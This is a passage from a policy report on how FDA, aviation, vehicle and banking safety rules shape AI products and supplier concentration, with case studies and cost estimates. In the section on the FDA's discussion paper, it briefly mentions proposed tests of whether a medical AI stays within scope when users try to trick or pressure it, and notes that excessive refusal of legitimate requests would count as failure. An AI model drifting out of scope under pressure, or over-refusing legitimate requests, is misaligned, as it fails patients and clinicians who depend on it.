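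Developers use general-purpose models freely for tasks that device rules do not cover, such as paperwork, but rarely in medical devices. This suggests that the rules discourage the use of such models in devices, although developers might have started with paperwork anyway because it is safer and easier than diagnosis. The pattern is weaker evidence of a shift towards specialist systems, because the companies Friedman describes kept the general-purpose model and chose a different task.

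### Woebot: a narrow product that closed

Woebot was a chatbot that used techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy to help people with anxiety and similar problems. Its conversations followed scripts, so a reviewer could in principle have read every possible reply. If narrow systems benefit from safety rules because they are easier to verify, Woebot should have benefited.

Woebot Health shut down its therapy chatbot at the end of June 2025. Aguilar (2025), in *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*, reports that the founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. These were a problem even before the company tried to add generative AI. That created another problem, because AI was moving quickly and the FDA had not explained how developers should test products built on language models.

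Woebot was easier to verify than a general chatbot, but that was not enough. If it had faced Rogers's average cost of $24 million for a Class II device and earned $10 from each user, it would have needed 2.4 million users to recover the cost. Darcy then kept a team of nine to work on a new product that will stay outside the FDA's authority, rather than building something narrower.

This is one founder's account, and founders have an interest in blaming regulators when a product fails. Woebot might have lost its users to ChatGPT under any rules. Still, the case shows how a safety standard could remove a sector-specific system from the market while leaving a general one available.

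The FDA has since started a pilot called TEMPO, in which companies can collect data from real patients without first obtaining authorisation. A company in Woebot's position might now be able to join. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

### UpDoc: a language model around a fixed algorithm

The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes UpDoc's app, which helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. A doctor uses a web portal to choose the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target blood sugar and the rule for changing the dose. The patient reports blood sugar, meals and symptoms by voice or text, and the software computes the next instruction from the doctor's settings.

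Suppose the doctor's rule is to add two units of insulin if the average of three morning readings is above 130. A patient tells the language model that the readings were 115, 120 and 125. The model extracts the three numbers, and a fixed algorithm calculates an average of 120 and leaves the dose unchanged. The model cannot invent a dose, but if it records 115 as 150, the average rises to about 132 and the algorithm wrongly adds two units.

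*First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), an analysis by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, identifies this extraction of facts as the main risk from the language model. It also cites reports from 2024 that UpDoc used GPT-4 and several Google models. If the authorised version works the same way, UpDoc's product is narrow but uses general-purpose models, which supports the weak reading of the shift claim but not the strong one.

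The narrow design made approval fairly cheap. UpDoc named the d-Nav System, an older insulin-dosing product with the same intended use, as its predecessor. The company submitted usability tests and software documentation but no clinical study. According to the FDA's database, the agency received the application on 29 September 2025 and cleared the app 85 days later. UpDoc had raised $18 million by the following June, so it probably spent much less than Rogers's $24 million average.

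Clearance also limits how the company can change the product. The FDA approved a plan that lets UpDoc add languages, new types of insulin and new ways of entering data without another application. Every change must keep the dosing deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same dose, so the plan does not allow the language model to choose doses.

Innolitics advises other developers to copy this approach by choosing one narrow regulated function before designing an AI agent, and by keeping the language model away from final clinical decisions unless they can validate that role. Innolitics sells this kind of advice, but that is partly why its recommendation is useful evidence of how device rules can influence a product's design before a company builds it.

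However, the rules may not explain UpDoc's design. The app grew out of a Stanford trial of a voice assistant for insulin that began in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. In UpDoc's later patents, a clinical algorithm still determines the dose. So the company may have started with a narrow system and added general-purpose models to it, the opposite of what the strong reading predicts.

### Why official counts missed UpDoc

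The Congressional Research Service wrote on 10 June 2026 that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device, although the FDA had cleared UpDoc almost six months earlier. The Service probably missed UpDoc because nothing in the public record would have alerted a researcher to its use of generative AI. UpDoc did not announce the clearance until 25 June, according to *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, a briefing by the law firm McGuireWoods. The FDA's decision summary mentions a "Conversation Service" but no language model, and its database lists the app as a "Calculator, Drug Dose".

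In September, well after UpDoc's announcement, a spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA still had not authorised a generative AI device. Poor records cannot fully explain this statement. The agency may not count a device as generative if a fixed algorithm makes the medical decision, or the version cleared in December may have had no language model. In June, Innolitics was unsure whether UpDoc's announcement referred to that version or a newer one, but Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) treats the December version as containing a language model.

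The official list is a poor test of the strong reading because it records what products are for and may omit the kind of model they contain. Other authorised devices could include language models that their public summaries do not mention.

### Aidoc: one model for fourteen findings

Aidoc makes AI software for hospitals. In January 2026 the FDA cleared its product for abdominal CT scans, which flags urgent cases so that doctors can read them sooner. Hall (2026), in *FDA Clears CT-Based AI Triage Platform from Aidoc*, reports that the product covers 14 findings, 11 of them newly cleared, and that Aidoc built it with a foundation model called CARE.

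CARE is broader than the model in the scan reader but much narrower than ChatGPT, because Aidoc developed it for clinical work. The product Aidoc built with it is also sector-specific, but does more than a typical older device. Aidoc's history under the device rules therefore does not support the strong reading, since the company used a broader model to make a broader product while staying in the same sector.

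Covering more findings makes verification harder. Aidoc reports that, on average across the 11 new findings, its software catches 97 per cent of real cases (sensitivity) and correctly leaves unflagged 98 per cent of scans without the problem (specificity). If the specificity were 98 per cent for every finding and the errors were independent, a scan with none of the 11 problems would have about a 20 per cent chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.98¹¹). The real figure is probably lower, because errors on the same scan tend to occur together. An average can also hide poor detection of a single finding.

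But a broad product can spread the fixed cost of approval over several findings. To use invented figures, if each application cost $3 million and the evidence for each finding cost another $500,000, 11 separate applications would cost $38.5 million, while one application covering all 11 findings would cost $8.5 million. With costs like these, the same rules could favour a specialist developer with a broad product over a start-up whose product detects only one condition.

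Aidoc's product does not conflict with the FDA's statement about generative AI, because it flags scans and does not write text. Aidoc and a subsidiary of Radiology Partners are also developing versions of the report writer, which interpret chest X-rays and draft reports. The FDA has given both versions a "breakthrough" designation, which gives a company closer contact with FDA reviewers but does not allow it to sell the product.

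| Product | Product layer | Model layer |
|---|---|---|
| Woebot | Sector-specific, but withdrawn | No general-purpose model; the company had tried to add one |
| UpDoc | One narrow use | Reportedly general-purpose models, kept away from dosing |
| Aidoc's abdominal CT software | Sector-specific, with 14 findings | Foundation model for clinical work |

### The advantage of making no medical claim

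OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026. Users can connect their medical records and data from services such as Apple Health, then ask questions about test results or prepare for an appointment. OpenAI says the product is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Epstein Becker Green, a law firm, notes that Anthropic made a similar disclaimer when it launched Claude for Healthcare four days later.

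If a specialist developer sells hospitals software that it says can find signs of kidney disease in blood tests, that claim makes the software a medical device. A patient can upload the same blood test to a general chatbot, but the chatbot's disclaimer may keep it outside the device rules.

If the general developer can avoid the rule altogether, a stricter rule puts the specialist further behind, whereas in the earlier break-even example it helped the specialist catch up. The specialist's extra cost grows from 15 with no rule to 25 at a strictness of 1 and 45 at a strictness of 3.

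Nicholas Jacobson, whose team developed the therapy chatbot Therabot, warned the FDA's advisers about this problem. He argues in *An Academic Perspective on Developing & Regulating Generative AI for Mental Health* that a narrow focus on companies that apply for approval penalises transparent developers and lets general-purpose models dominate by default. This focus also gives the makers of those models a reason to avoid medical claims. Jacobson has an interest in the outcome, since Therabot took more than 100 people and 100,000 hours to develop and competes with chatbots that had no such preparation.

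Evidence from mental health gives his argument some support. Steptoe, another law firm, reports that the FDA has not authorised any AI device for mental health. Yet *Harvard Business Review* ranked therapy and companionship as the most common use of generative AI in 2025, and OpenAI says that more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide.

Specialists can avoid medical claims too. Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative AI feature in 2024 that gives wellness recommendations, and said it did not need FDA review. The makers of the mental health chatbots Ash and Wysa also say their products do not treat or diagnose illness. But a specialist usually loses more by dropping the claim. A hospital may have little use for kidney software that does not claim to detect kidney disease, whereas people value ChatGPT for many other reasons.

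General developers still face some legal risk. According to Steptoe, a court in San Francisco is handling about a dozen lawsuits over ChatGPT's role in suicides and other mental health harms, and Pennsylvania has sued Character.AI because its chatbots allegedly posed as licensed psychiatrists. Illinois and Rhode Island have banned therapy provided by AI. Jacobson objects that such bans suppress clinical products but do not affect unregulated companion chatbots.

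ChatGPT Health's launch also excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The law firm Epstein Becker Green connects this with the EU AI Act, which may classify health AI as high-risk. The Act is not British or Swiss law, so it cannot fully explain the exclusions, and privacy rules are another plausible reason. A developer of general-purpose AI that dislikes a country's rules can launch elsewhere first.

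### Could the FDA regulate chatbots anyway?

The FDA may be able to look past a disclaimer. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue that ChatGPT Health already meets the legal definition. Their argument has three steps:

1. The law covers any product intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, and one such function can be enough even if the product has other uses.
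2. Besides advertising, design and distribution, the FDA can consider what the company knows about how customers use the product.
3. OpenAI knows that people ask ChatGPT about their health. If ChatGPT Health has no safeguards to stop people using it for diagnosis, that is a feature of its design.

A company's knowledge of how people use its product is the weakest part of the argument. Search companies also know that people look up their symptoms, and it would be absurd to treat every search engine as a medical device. The product's design is better evidence, because a company that invites people to upload their laboratory results should expect them to ask what is wrong with them. But regulators and courts would still have to decide whether explaining a result is the same as diagnosing a disease, and the FDA has not used this argument against ChatGPT Health.

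Reason's *Chatbots Are Not Medical Devices*, a commentary in a libertarian magazine, argues instead that mental health chatbots should not be regulated as medical devices. It compares them to educational tools that teach coping skills, and contrasts them with Rejoyn and DaylightRx, two apps that the FDA regulates because they claim to treat particular conditions. It argues that millions of Americans cannot find a therapist, and that regulation would raise the price of a cheap service that is available at any hour.

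The concern about access is serious, but two of the article's supporting points are weak. It highlights the FDA's annual registration fee of $11,423, but that is less than 0.05 per cent of Rogers's average cost for a Class II device, and the main expense is the evidence. The article also says that these chatbots do not treat illness, yet it praises Therabot for reducing symptoms of depression by 51 per cent, which, if reliable, would look very much like treatment.

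Whether FDA rules would push AI towards sector-specific systems depends partly on which chatbots the FDA would regulate. If it regulated only specialist apps such as Ash and Wysa, it would burden them but not their general-purpose competitors. If it also regulated ChatGPT Health, OpenAI could pay for evidence, restrict what the product answers, or withdraw it. Restricting the answers would make the product narrower without changing the model.

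### The FDA's 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on how it might regulate generative AI devices. According to the FDA's page *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the paper is not guidance, does not change policy and does not address whether the agency has the legal power to adopt the ideas in it.

The paper proposes judging risk on two scales. The first measures how directly the software leads to action, from general information, through advice to do something specific, to acting under a doctor's supervision and finally acting alone. The second measures how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong answer. Innolitics reports these examples:

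| What the software does | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advises an action | Hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy | Whether to go to hospital with chest pain |
| Acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

Neither scale measures how many things the underlying model can do. A general-purpose model that only explains poison ivy would carry less risk than a specialist model that starts stroke treatment by itself. The proposal therefore gives developers a reason to limit a product's actions, as UpDoc did, but no direct reason to use a narrower model.

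The FDA also would not treat a specific instruction as general information just because it came with a disclaimer such as "talk to your doctor." That could matter for chatbots, but only if they are devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's alert, notes that the FDA's paper does not specify which generative AI functions are devices. The FDA's paper therefore leaves the main advantage of ChatGPT Health's disclaimer in place.

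### Testing a device like a doctor

Regulators usually test software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. The discussion paper, as quoted in Eglovitch (2026), *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, says that for generative AI the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical". Wang and colleagues identified the same difficulty with general-purpose systems, which supports the premise that such systems are harder to verify.

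The FDA suggests testing the competence of generative AI devices much as medical schools test trainee doctors. An examiner cannot give a trainee every possible case, so the trainee takes exams, works under supervision and faces further checks later. A device would first take standard tests of safety, clinical skill and reliability, along with tests of its conduct if it can act by itself. The company would then confirm the results in more realistic settings, for example by running the device on past patients' records or letting it work unseen alongside doctors without affecting care. Only some devices would need a full clinical trial.

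Companies would have to test the finished device and could not rely on tests of the foundation model alone. For a report-writing device, they would have to test the model together with its instructions, document search and limits on what users can ask. One proposed test checks whether a device stays within its intended scope when users try to trick or pressure it into doing something else. A device would also fail if it refused too many legitimate requests. The maker of a simple scan classifier would have much less to prove, because users can't hold an open-ended conversation with its product.

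Competency testing could favour either broad or specialised AI systems. A well-chosen exam might let a developer verify a broad medical assistant without testing each use separately, which would reduce the advantage of specialised systems, while a long list of extra tests for open-ended products would increase it. The paper does not specify how much evidence each level of risk would require, so it is not yet possible to tell which effect would be larger. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026), an expert on device regulation, considers the approach mostly a new name for ordinary product testing.

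The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Suppose a company must now spend $10 million on evidence before it can sell anything. Under the new arrangement, it might instead spend $2 million before launch and $2 million a year on monitoring, or $12 million over five years. The total is higher, but a start-up with only $5 million could now afford to enter the market. Innolitics strongly favours this change, arguing that evidence requirements can bankrupt companies before they reach the market. Lenz doubts it will happen, because the FDA has offered similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them.

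The paper places fewer demands on the companies that supply the models. A general developer could volunteer a confidential file on its model, with information such as the origin of its training data and its known failures in health care, which device makers could cite in their own applications. But the device maker would still have to prove that the finished device works. This resembles the case in Laufer and colleagues' game where the safety floor binds only the specialist. The FDA acknowledges that model developers have "limited incentive to disclose". They may also update a model without the device maker's agreement, which could force the device maker to repeat tests it has already paid for.

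### What followed the comment deadline

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments with competing advice. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) describes lobbying by healthcare provider groups that want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices.

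The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) is the most relevant response to the claim that safety standards push AI towards sector-specific systems. The Chamber, a business federation whose members include both device makers and suppliers of foundation models, opposes testing for generalised "competency". It wants the FDA to test how well a device performs specific tasks, such as gathering information from a patient or recognising an emergency, under its intended conditions of use. If the FDA follows this advice, a developer of a broad assistant would need evidence for many tasks and a specialist for only a few, so specialists would be more likely to keep their advantage in verification.

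The Chamber also warns against sharp boundaries between risk categories. If a small change in wording or function greatly reduces the evidence required, companies may design products to fall just inside the easier category even when the danger is almost the same. The boundary between wellness products and medical devices already creates this incentive.

Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reports that in early November the FDA was still planning to develop a policy. Covington warns that formal rules could be months or years away. The agency published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and its final guidance on pre-approved changes to them in August 2025. It authorised the first plans for such changes in 2020, so before the final guidance companies learned from individual decisions what was acceptable. UpDoc's clearance may similarly guide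 developers of language models, but the summary never mentions the language model, so they can learn little from it.

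## AI in aircraft, road vehicles and banks

Medical device rules depend on a product's claimed purpose, so a general chatbot can stay outside them with a disclaimer. That is much harder in aviation and driving, because a company cannot sell a system that steers a car and deny that it is meant for driving. A bank has to answer for any AI system it uses, whoever built it. If safety rules favour narrower systems mainly when the rules are unavoidable, the effect should be easier to see in these three industries than in health care.

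### Aviation: approval for declared conditions

Engineers traditionally develop aircraft software from written requirements, such as that an alarm must sound when the aircraft drops below a set height. They can trace such a requirement to particular lines of code and test them. A neural network that has learned to recognise runways from thousands of photographs contains no line of code that defines a runway. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (2025) therefore calls the requirement-driven framework unsuitable for certifying AI-based systems. The US Federal Aviation Administration takes the same view in *Technical Discipline*, a page on its machine-learning research.

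Testing alone cannot show that an aircraft system is safe enough. Regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. By a standard statistical rule, *n* hours without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below 3/*n*. A manufacturer would need three billion flight hours without a failure to show a rate below one in a billion, so it also needs evidence about how it built the system.

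The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed rules on what that evidence should be. The proposal, NPA 2025-07, turns the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into detailed specifications for aviation. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers AI that assists people and AI that works alongside them. EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to fit this general framework to the rules for each part of aviation.

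In a 2026 paper for aviation authorities, EASA explains that a developer must provide evidence that the system works safely "within its declared operational domain". The evidence includes robustness tests, control over changes to the system, and checks on how the developer collected, selected and labelled its data. The developer must also define the machine-learning component's operational design domain, the range of conditions in which that component is supposed to work.

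Suppose a company makes a camera system that finds the runway during landing. It might define the domain by light, visibility, runway surface, height and angle of approach. If engineers divide each of these into four bands, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, and they can check that their images cover every one that could occur. Defining even a domain like this is difficult. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), a paper from the German Aerospace Center, notes that developers have no further guidance on how to do it, and proposes a method.

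No comparable list exists for a general-purpose model that answers pilots' typed questions. The company could instead fine-tune a general vision model to find runways, which would make the inputs as limited as before. But the company did not collect the model's original training data, and the supplier might refuse to disclose it. If EASA applies its data requirements to the original training as well as the fine-tuning, a specialist model could be the only practical choice.

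EASA's approach gives more direct support than anything in the medical device rules to the strong version of the claim that sectoral standards shift AI towards sector-specific systems. The FDA's discussion paper concentrates on the finished device, but EASA also examines how developers train the model, which is where general-purpose models are at their greatest disadvantage.

American policy is similar. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, requires evidence that AI is safe before it is used in aviation. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* explains that the FAA separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting and may become less safe. Even a fixed system needs new safety evidence whenever its developer updates it, and the roadmap, as quoted by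 Unmanned Airspace, acknowledges that this limits how often it can be updated. Developers of general-purpose AI may release several models a year, so an aircraft supplier that used one would probably have to stay on an older version after newer ones came out.

The FAA also prefers to approve AI one use at a time, according to Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, an article on an industry panel. One speaker described a system that detects obstacles on the ground and stops the aircraft without the pilot's help. This process suits a developer with one well-defined product better than one offering an assistant for the whole cockpit.

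But strict rules could also exclude specialist AI. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, as calling "black box" systems unsuitable where people cannot understand or track their decisions. The reasoning of a neural network that only finds runways may be as hard to follow as a larger model's. If EASA adopted a strict version of this objection, manufacturers might keep conventional software and use neither kind of AI.

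*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US report on research up to September 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. The approval process clearly favours narrow products, but too few have been approved to show whether it has led developers to give up broader systems. There is even less evidence about its effect on the number of suppliers.

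### Road vehicles: new rules and few driverless services

In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules were due to take effect in late July, and their supporters include China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the United States, according to ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

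The manufacturer must show that its system can do all of the driving, including steering, braking, and watching and responding to traffic. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), it needs a safety management system for finding and controlling hazards. It must test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and keep monitoring it after sale. It must also write a safety case, which the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to put on the market.

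The vehicle rules rely more on safety management systems and safety cases than on strict pass marks, according to a meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs. A manufacturer can probably reuse much of one safety management system across many vehicles, which spreads the fixed cost and favours companies with large ranges. But a newcomer with an unusual vehicle might prefer writing a safety case to passing a test designed for older cars.

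The UN rules do not change American law without separate rulemaking. Federal regulators have traditionally let manufacturers certify their own vehicles against safety standards, while states decide whether driverless services may operate. California is among the stricter states and issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment. In 2025 about 30 companies could test with a safety driver, but only Waymo, Nuro and Mercedes-Benz held deployment permits, and the Mercedes system still needed a person ready to take over.

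Few companies carried the public in driverless vehicles at the end of 2025. Waymo had the only large paid service in the United States. Amazon's Zoox offered free rides, and Tesla's robotaxis still carried safety monitors on public trips. The main Chinese operators were Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide.

Two well-funded American developers had already left. Argo AI closed in 2022 after Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding it, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Ford said profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were still a long way off. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion. It blamed growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

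Enforcement contributed to Cruise's failure. In October 2023, one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, and California suspended its driverless permits. Argo faced no such suspension, but its owners still decided the technology would take too long to become profitable.

Development costs are therefore the main reason there are so few American operators. Companies with billions of dollars and permission to test could not finish a product that their owners thought was worth funding. If approval rules were the main obstacle, many companies should have had working systems waiting for permission, as the makers of reclassified medical devices apparently did.

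Safety itself still accounts for much of the development cost. American drivers have slightly more than one fatal crash per 100 million miles. By the same statistical rule as in aviation, a company would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to be 95 per cent confident that its system's rate was below one per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour around the clock would take almost 14 years to drive that far, while a fleet of 3,000 would take less than six months.

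A careful company would want this kind of evidence even if no regulator asked for it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that self-driving cars took two decades to develop because of the same problem. Each improvement let the cars collect better data, but safety limited how much more they could drive at each step. Repealing the approval rules would not remove that limit, and a company with a large fleet would keep its advantage.

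Driving systems are already sector-specific products, but the models inside them have become more general. In 2024 Waymo published research on EMMA, an experimental driving model built on Google's general-purpose Gemini. EMMA could process only a few camera frames at a time and did not use the laser and radar sensors that Waymo's cars carry. By December 2025, Waymo had described a component of its main system that it trained using Gemini and fine-tuned on driving data to help with rare situations, such as a vehicle on fire.

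Waymo surrounds that component with specialist software and tests the whole car, the same arrangement as the report writer's. Developers are adopting this arrangement in an industry where a mistake can kill someone within seconds, which is strong evidence that serious safety demands don't always lead to narrower models.

### Banks: checking the user of the model

Banking supervisors examine how a bank chooses, tests and controls the models it uses, but they rarely approve an AI product before sale. These models include ordinary statistical formulas, such as one that estimates whether a borrower will repay a loan.

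In April 2026 the main US banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The OCC, the federal regulator of national banks, says in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that a bank should check that a model's design makes sense, compare its predictions with what happens, and keep monitoring it. For example, if a model predicts that 50 of 1,000 borrowers will default and 90 do, the bank should find out whether the model is wrong or the economy has changed.

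The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, although banks' general duties to manage risk still apply to generative AI, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A bank will not face criticism from supervisors merely for failing to follow it, so it is not a binding sectoral safety standard.

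Regulators have since set more specific expectations. A 2026 OCC framework sets out how examiners should assess banks' use of AI, which it calls "Super Intelligence". It includes a defined purpose and permitted use for each system, a risk classification, human control, testing and checks on suppliers. State regulators, who supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, received their own examination questions and risk tiers in September (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

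Requiring a defined purpose should narrow how AI is used. A bank might allow an assistant to summarise complaints but not to decide on compensation. But one general-purpose model could serve 50 such purposes, so the requirement gives a bank little reason to buy a specialist model for each.

British banks seem to be behaving this way. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) surveyed 196 firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that generative AI made up 56 per cent of the firms' AI systems, and that operations and IT were the largest area of use. Among the 105 firms that answered the detailed questions, 80 per cent had deployed AI agents, but only 2 per cent had given any of them broad autonomy. No more than 9 per cent expected to use agents within a year for sensitive tasks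 such as executing trades or starting payments.

### How few suppliers do banks rely on?

The British surveys show growing use of outside suppliers. The earlier figures in the table come mainly from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024).

| Measure | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 58% | 75% | 86% |
| AI systems from third parties | 17% | 33% | 39% |
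| Third-party share of the most important systems | No data | 35% | 53% |
| Top three providers' share of cloud services | No data | 73% | 79% (cloud and computing) |

The regulators warn against comparing the years too closely, because the firms and questions changed. Concentration is high even without the trend. If three providers hold 79 per cent of relationships, the HHI must be at least about 2,080, the value if the three had equal shares and all the others were tiny. That is above the 1,800-point threshold for a highly concentrated market, although a count of relationships is only a rough substitute for shares of revenue.

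The top three providers of AI models accounted for 44 per cent of reported providers in a 2024 survey. That is consistent with a Herfindahl-Hirschman index anywhere from about 650 to 1,940, so concentration could have been low or high. Much has changed since that survey, in which foundation models made up only 17 per cent of AI uses.

A more recent international survey, Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, found that 63 per cent of industry respondents used internal systems built on outside foundation models. OpenAI's models were in use at 76 per cent of them, Google's at 57 per cent, Anthropic's at 35 per cent and DeepSeek's at 15 per cent. These figures total 183 per cent, so many firms use more than one supplier. A bank that already uses two could shift work away from either more easily than a bank that relies on one, which somewhat limits each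 supplier's power.

### Does due diligence favour the largest suppliers?

Before buying from an outside company, a bank is expected to investigate its security, finances and ability to keep operating. These checks could easily favour a company the bank already knows. Suppose a full investigation costs £200,000, while the extra checks for adding an AI model to an existing cloud contract cost £20,000. A start-up has to offer £180,000 more in value to win the contract. That difference may hardly matter to a large bank that expects to save £10 million, but it could determine which supplier a small bank chooses if it expects to save only £300,000.

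The start-up faces the problem again with each new customer. If 30 banks investigate it separately, together they spend £6 million, and its staff must answer 30 sets of questions. A shared standard would avoid much of this repetition. RegAlert's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026), which covers the Bank of England's meetings with regulated firms, lists minimum standards for outside AI suppliers among the recommendations. Such standards would resemble the floor on the general developer that helped the specialist in Laufer and colleagues' game.

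These figures are invented, and no study has measured how due diligence changes banks' choice of AI supplier. The British survey supports the argument indirectly. Information security and operational resilience limited the use of third-party AI at 40 per cent of firms, and 34 per cent complained that they knew too little about how outside systems work. A well-known supplier may reassure a bank about security but could disclose less about its model than a small specialist.

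Other explanations for the concentration are at least as strong. Training large models is expensive under any rules, and the biggest cloud companies also dominate industries without bank-style supervision. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* notes that larger firms across the economy adopted AI at more than twice the rate of smaller ones, so banking rules cannot be the main reason for that gap. Due diligence probably helps the largest suppliers, especially when they sell to small banks, but nobody knows by how much.

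Regulators have started to address the problem. The Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* describes joint work with industry on concentration among outside model providers. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) reports that four US agencies proposed new guidance on third-party risk in September 2026, along with a statement on small banks' dealings with the companies that run their core systems.

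### Older models in high-consequence decisions

Narayanan and Kapoor seem to offer broader evidence for the shift claim. They listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting their future, including insurance risk, criminal risk and child maltreatment. Most used decades-old statistical methods, usually regression, which combines a few chosen facts into a score. They found none that used transformers, the kind of neural network behind modern language models.

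They argue that safety is a major reason. A complex model can fail in ways its developers do not anticipate. For example, a sepsis prediction tool from Epic, a medical records company, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was partly detecting a diagnosis the doctor had made.

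A list of methods in use cannot show that rules led anyone to build new specialist systems. An insurer that has predicted claims with a regression model since 1995 is using a specialist model, but it has kept an old method rather than moved away from general-purpose AI. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves treat the list as evidence of slow adoption.

The list also does not isolate the effect of regulation, because many of these uses, such as predicting child maltreatment, have no equivalent of aircraft certification. Organisations may prefer regression because they have little data, because staff can explain the result, or because replacing an old system is inconvenient. The Epic example is also a reason not to assume that narrow systems are safe, since that tool was used only to predict sepsis.

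The British survey suggests that old and new methods can coexist, since banks have quickly adopted generative AI for office work and programming but have kept AI agents away from payments and trades. If banks eventually replace their old credit formulas with new models built only for lending, that will support the strong reading. If they instead use a general-purpose model for lending after years of testing, the rules will have delayed its use without making AI more specialised.

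| Sector | What is approved | Effect on breadth of system | Effect on number of suppliers | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | A system for a stated function in declared conditions | Narrower products; possibly narrower models | Unknown | Weak, because EASA's rules are still proposals and few products exist |
| Road vehicles | A driving system and its safety case under UN rules; often the service's permit in US states | Products were already narrow; some models are getting broader | Few operators, mainly because development is expensive | Moderate on exits; weak on breadth |
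| Banking | Usually no product; supervisors examine the bank's controls | Narrower permitted uses of general-purpose models | Probably favours large suppliers, by an unknown amount | Good on reliance; weak on its causes |

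## Compliance costs and firm size: estimates for AI rules and measured effects of privacy law

Nobody has measured what AI rules cost aircraft suppliers, carmakers or banks of different sizes. The closest evidence comes from two EU laws that apply across sectors. The many cost estimates for the EU AI Act are all forecasts, because its requirements for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since May 2018, and economists have measured its effects on entry, profits and concentration.

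### Where the 17 per cent figure comes from

High-risk systems under the AI Act include AI that performs a safety function in certain regulated products, and AI for listed purposes such as ranking job applicants. Critics often warn that compliance will raise the cost of developing such a system by up to 17 per cent, or cost up to €400,000. Both figures come from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), a report for the European Commission by the think tank CEPS and two consultancies.

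The 17 per cent figure is based on a hypothetical average AI system that cost €170,000 to develop. The compliance cost was calculated by splitting five requirements from a 2020 policy paper into tasks and estimating how long the tasks would take. The total was 343 hours of work at €32 an hour, plus extra staff, security tests and data.

| Requirement | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
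| Documents and record-keeping | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 (17.2% of €170,000) |

This total is for a company that does none of the work already. Most companies already test their software and keep some records, and Renda and colleagues allow for this by putting the cost at €18,629, or 11 per cent. The allowance is rough because it depends on how much data each industry uses and on an assumption that even the best-prepared industry could avoid only half the cost.

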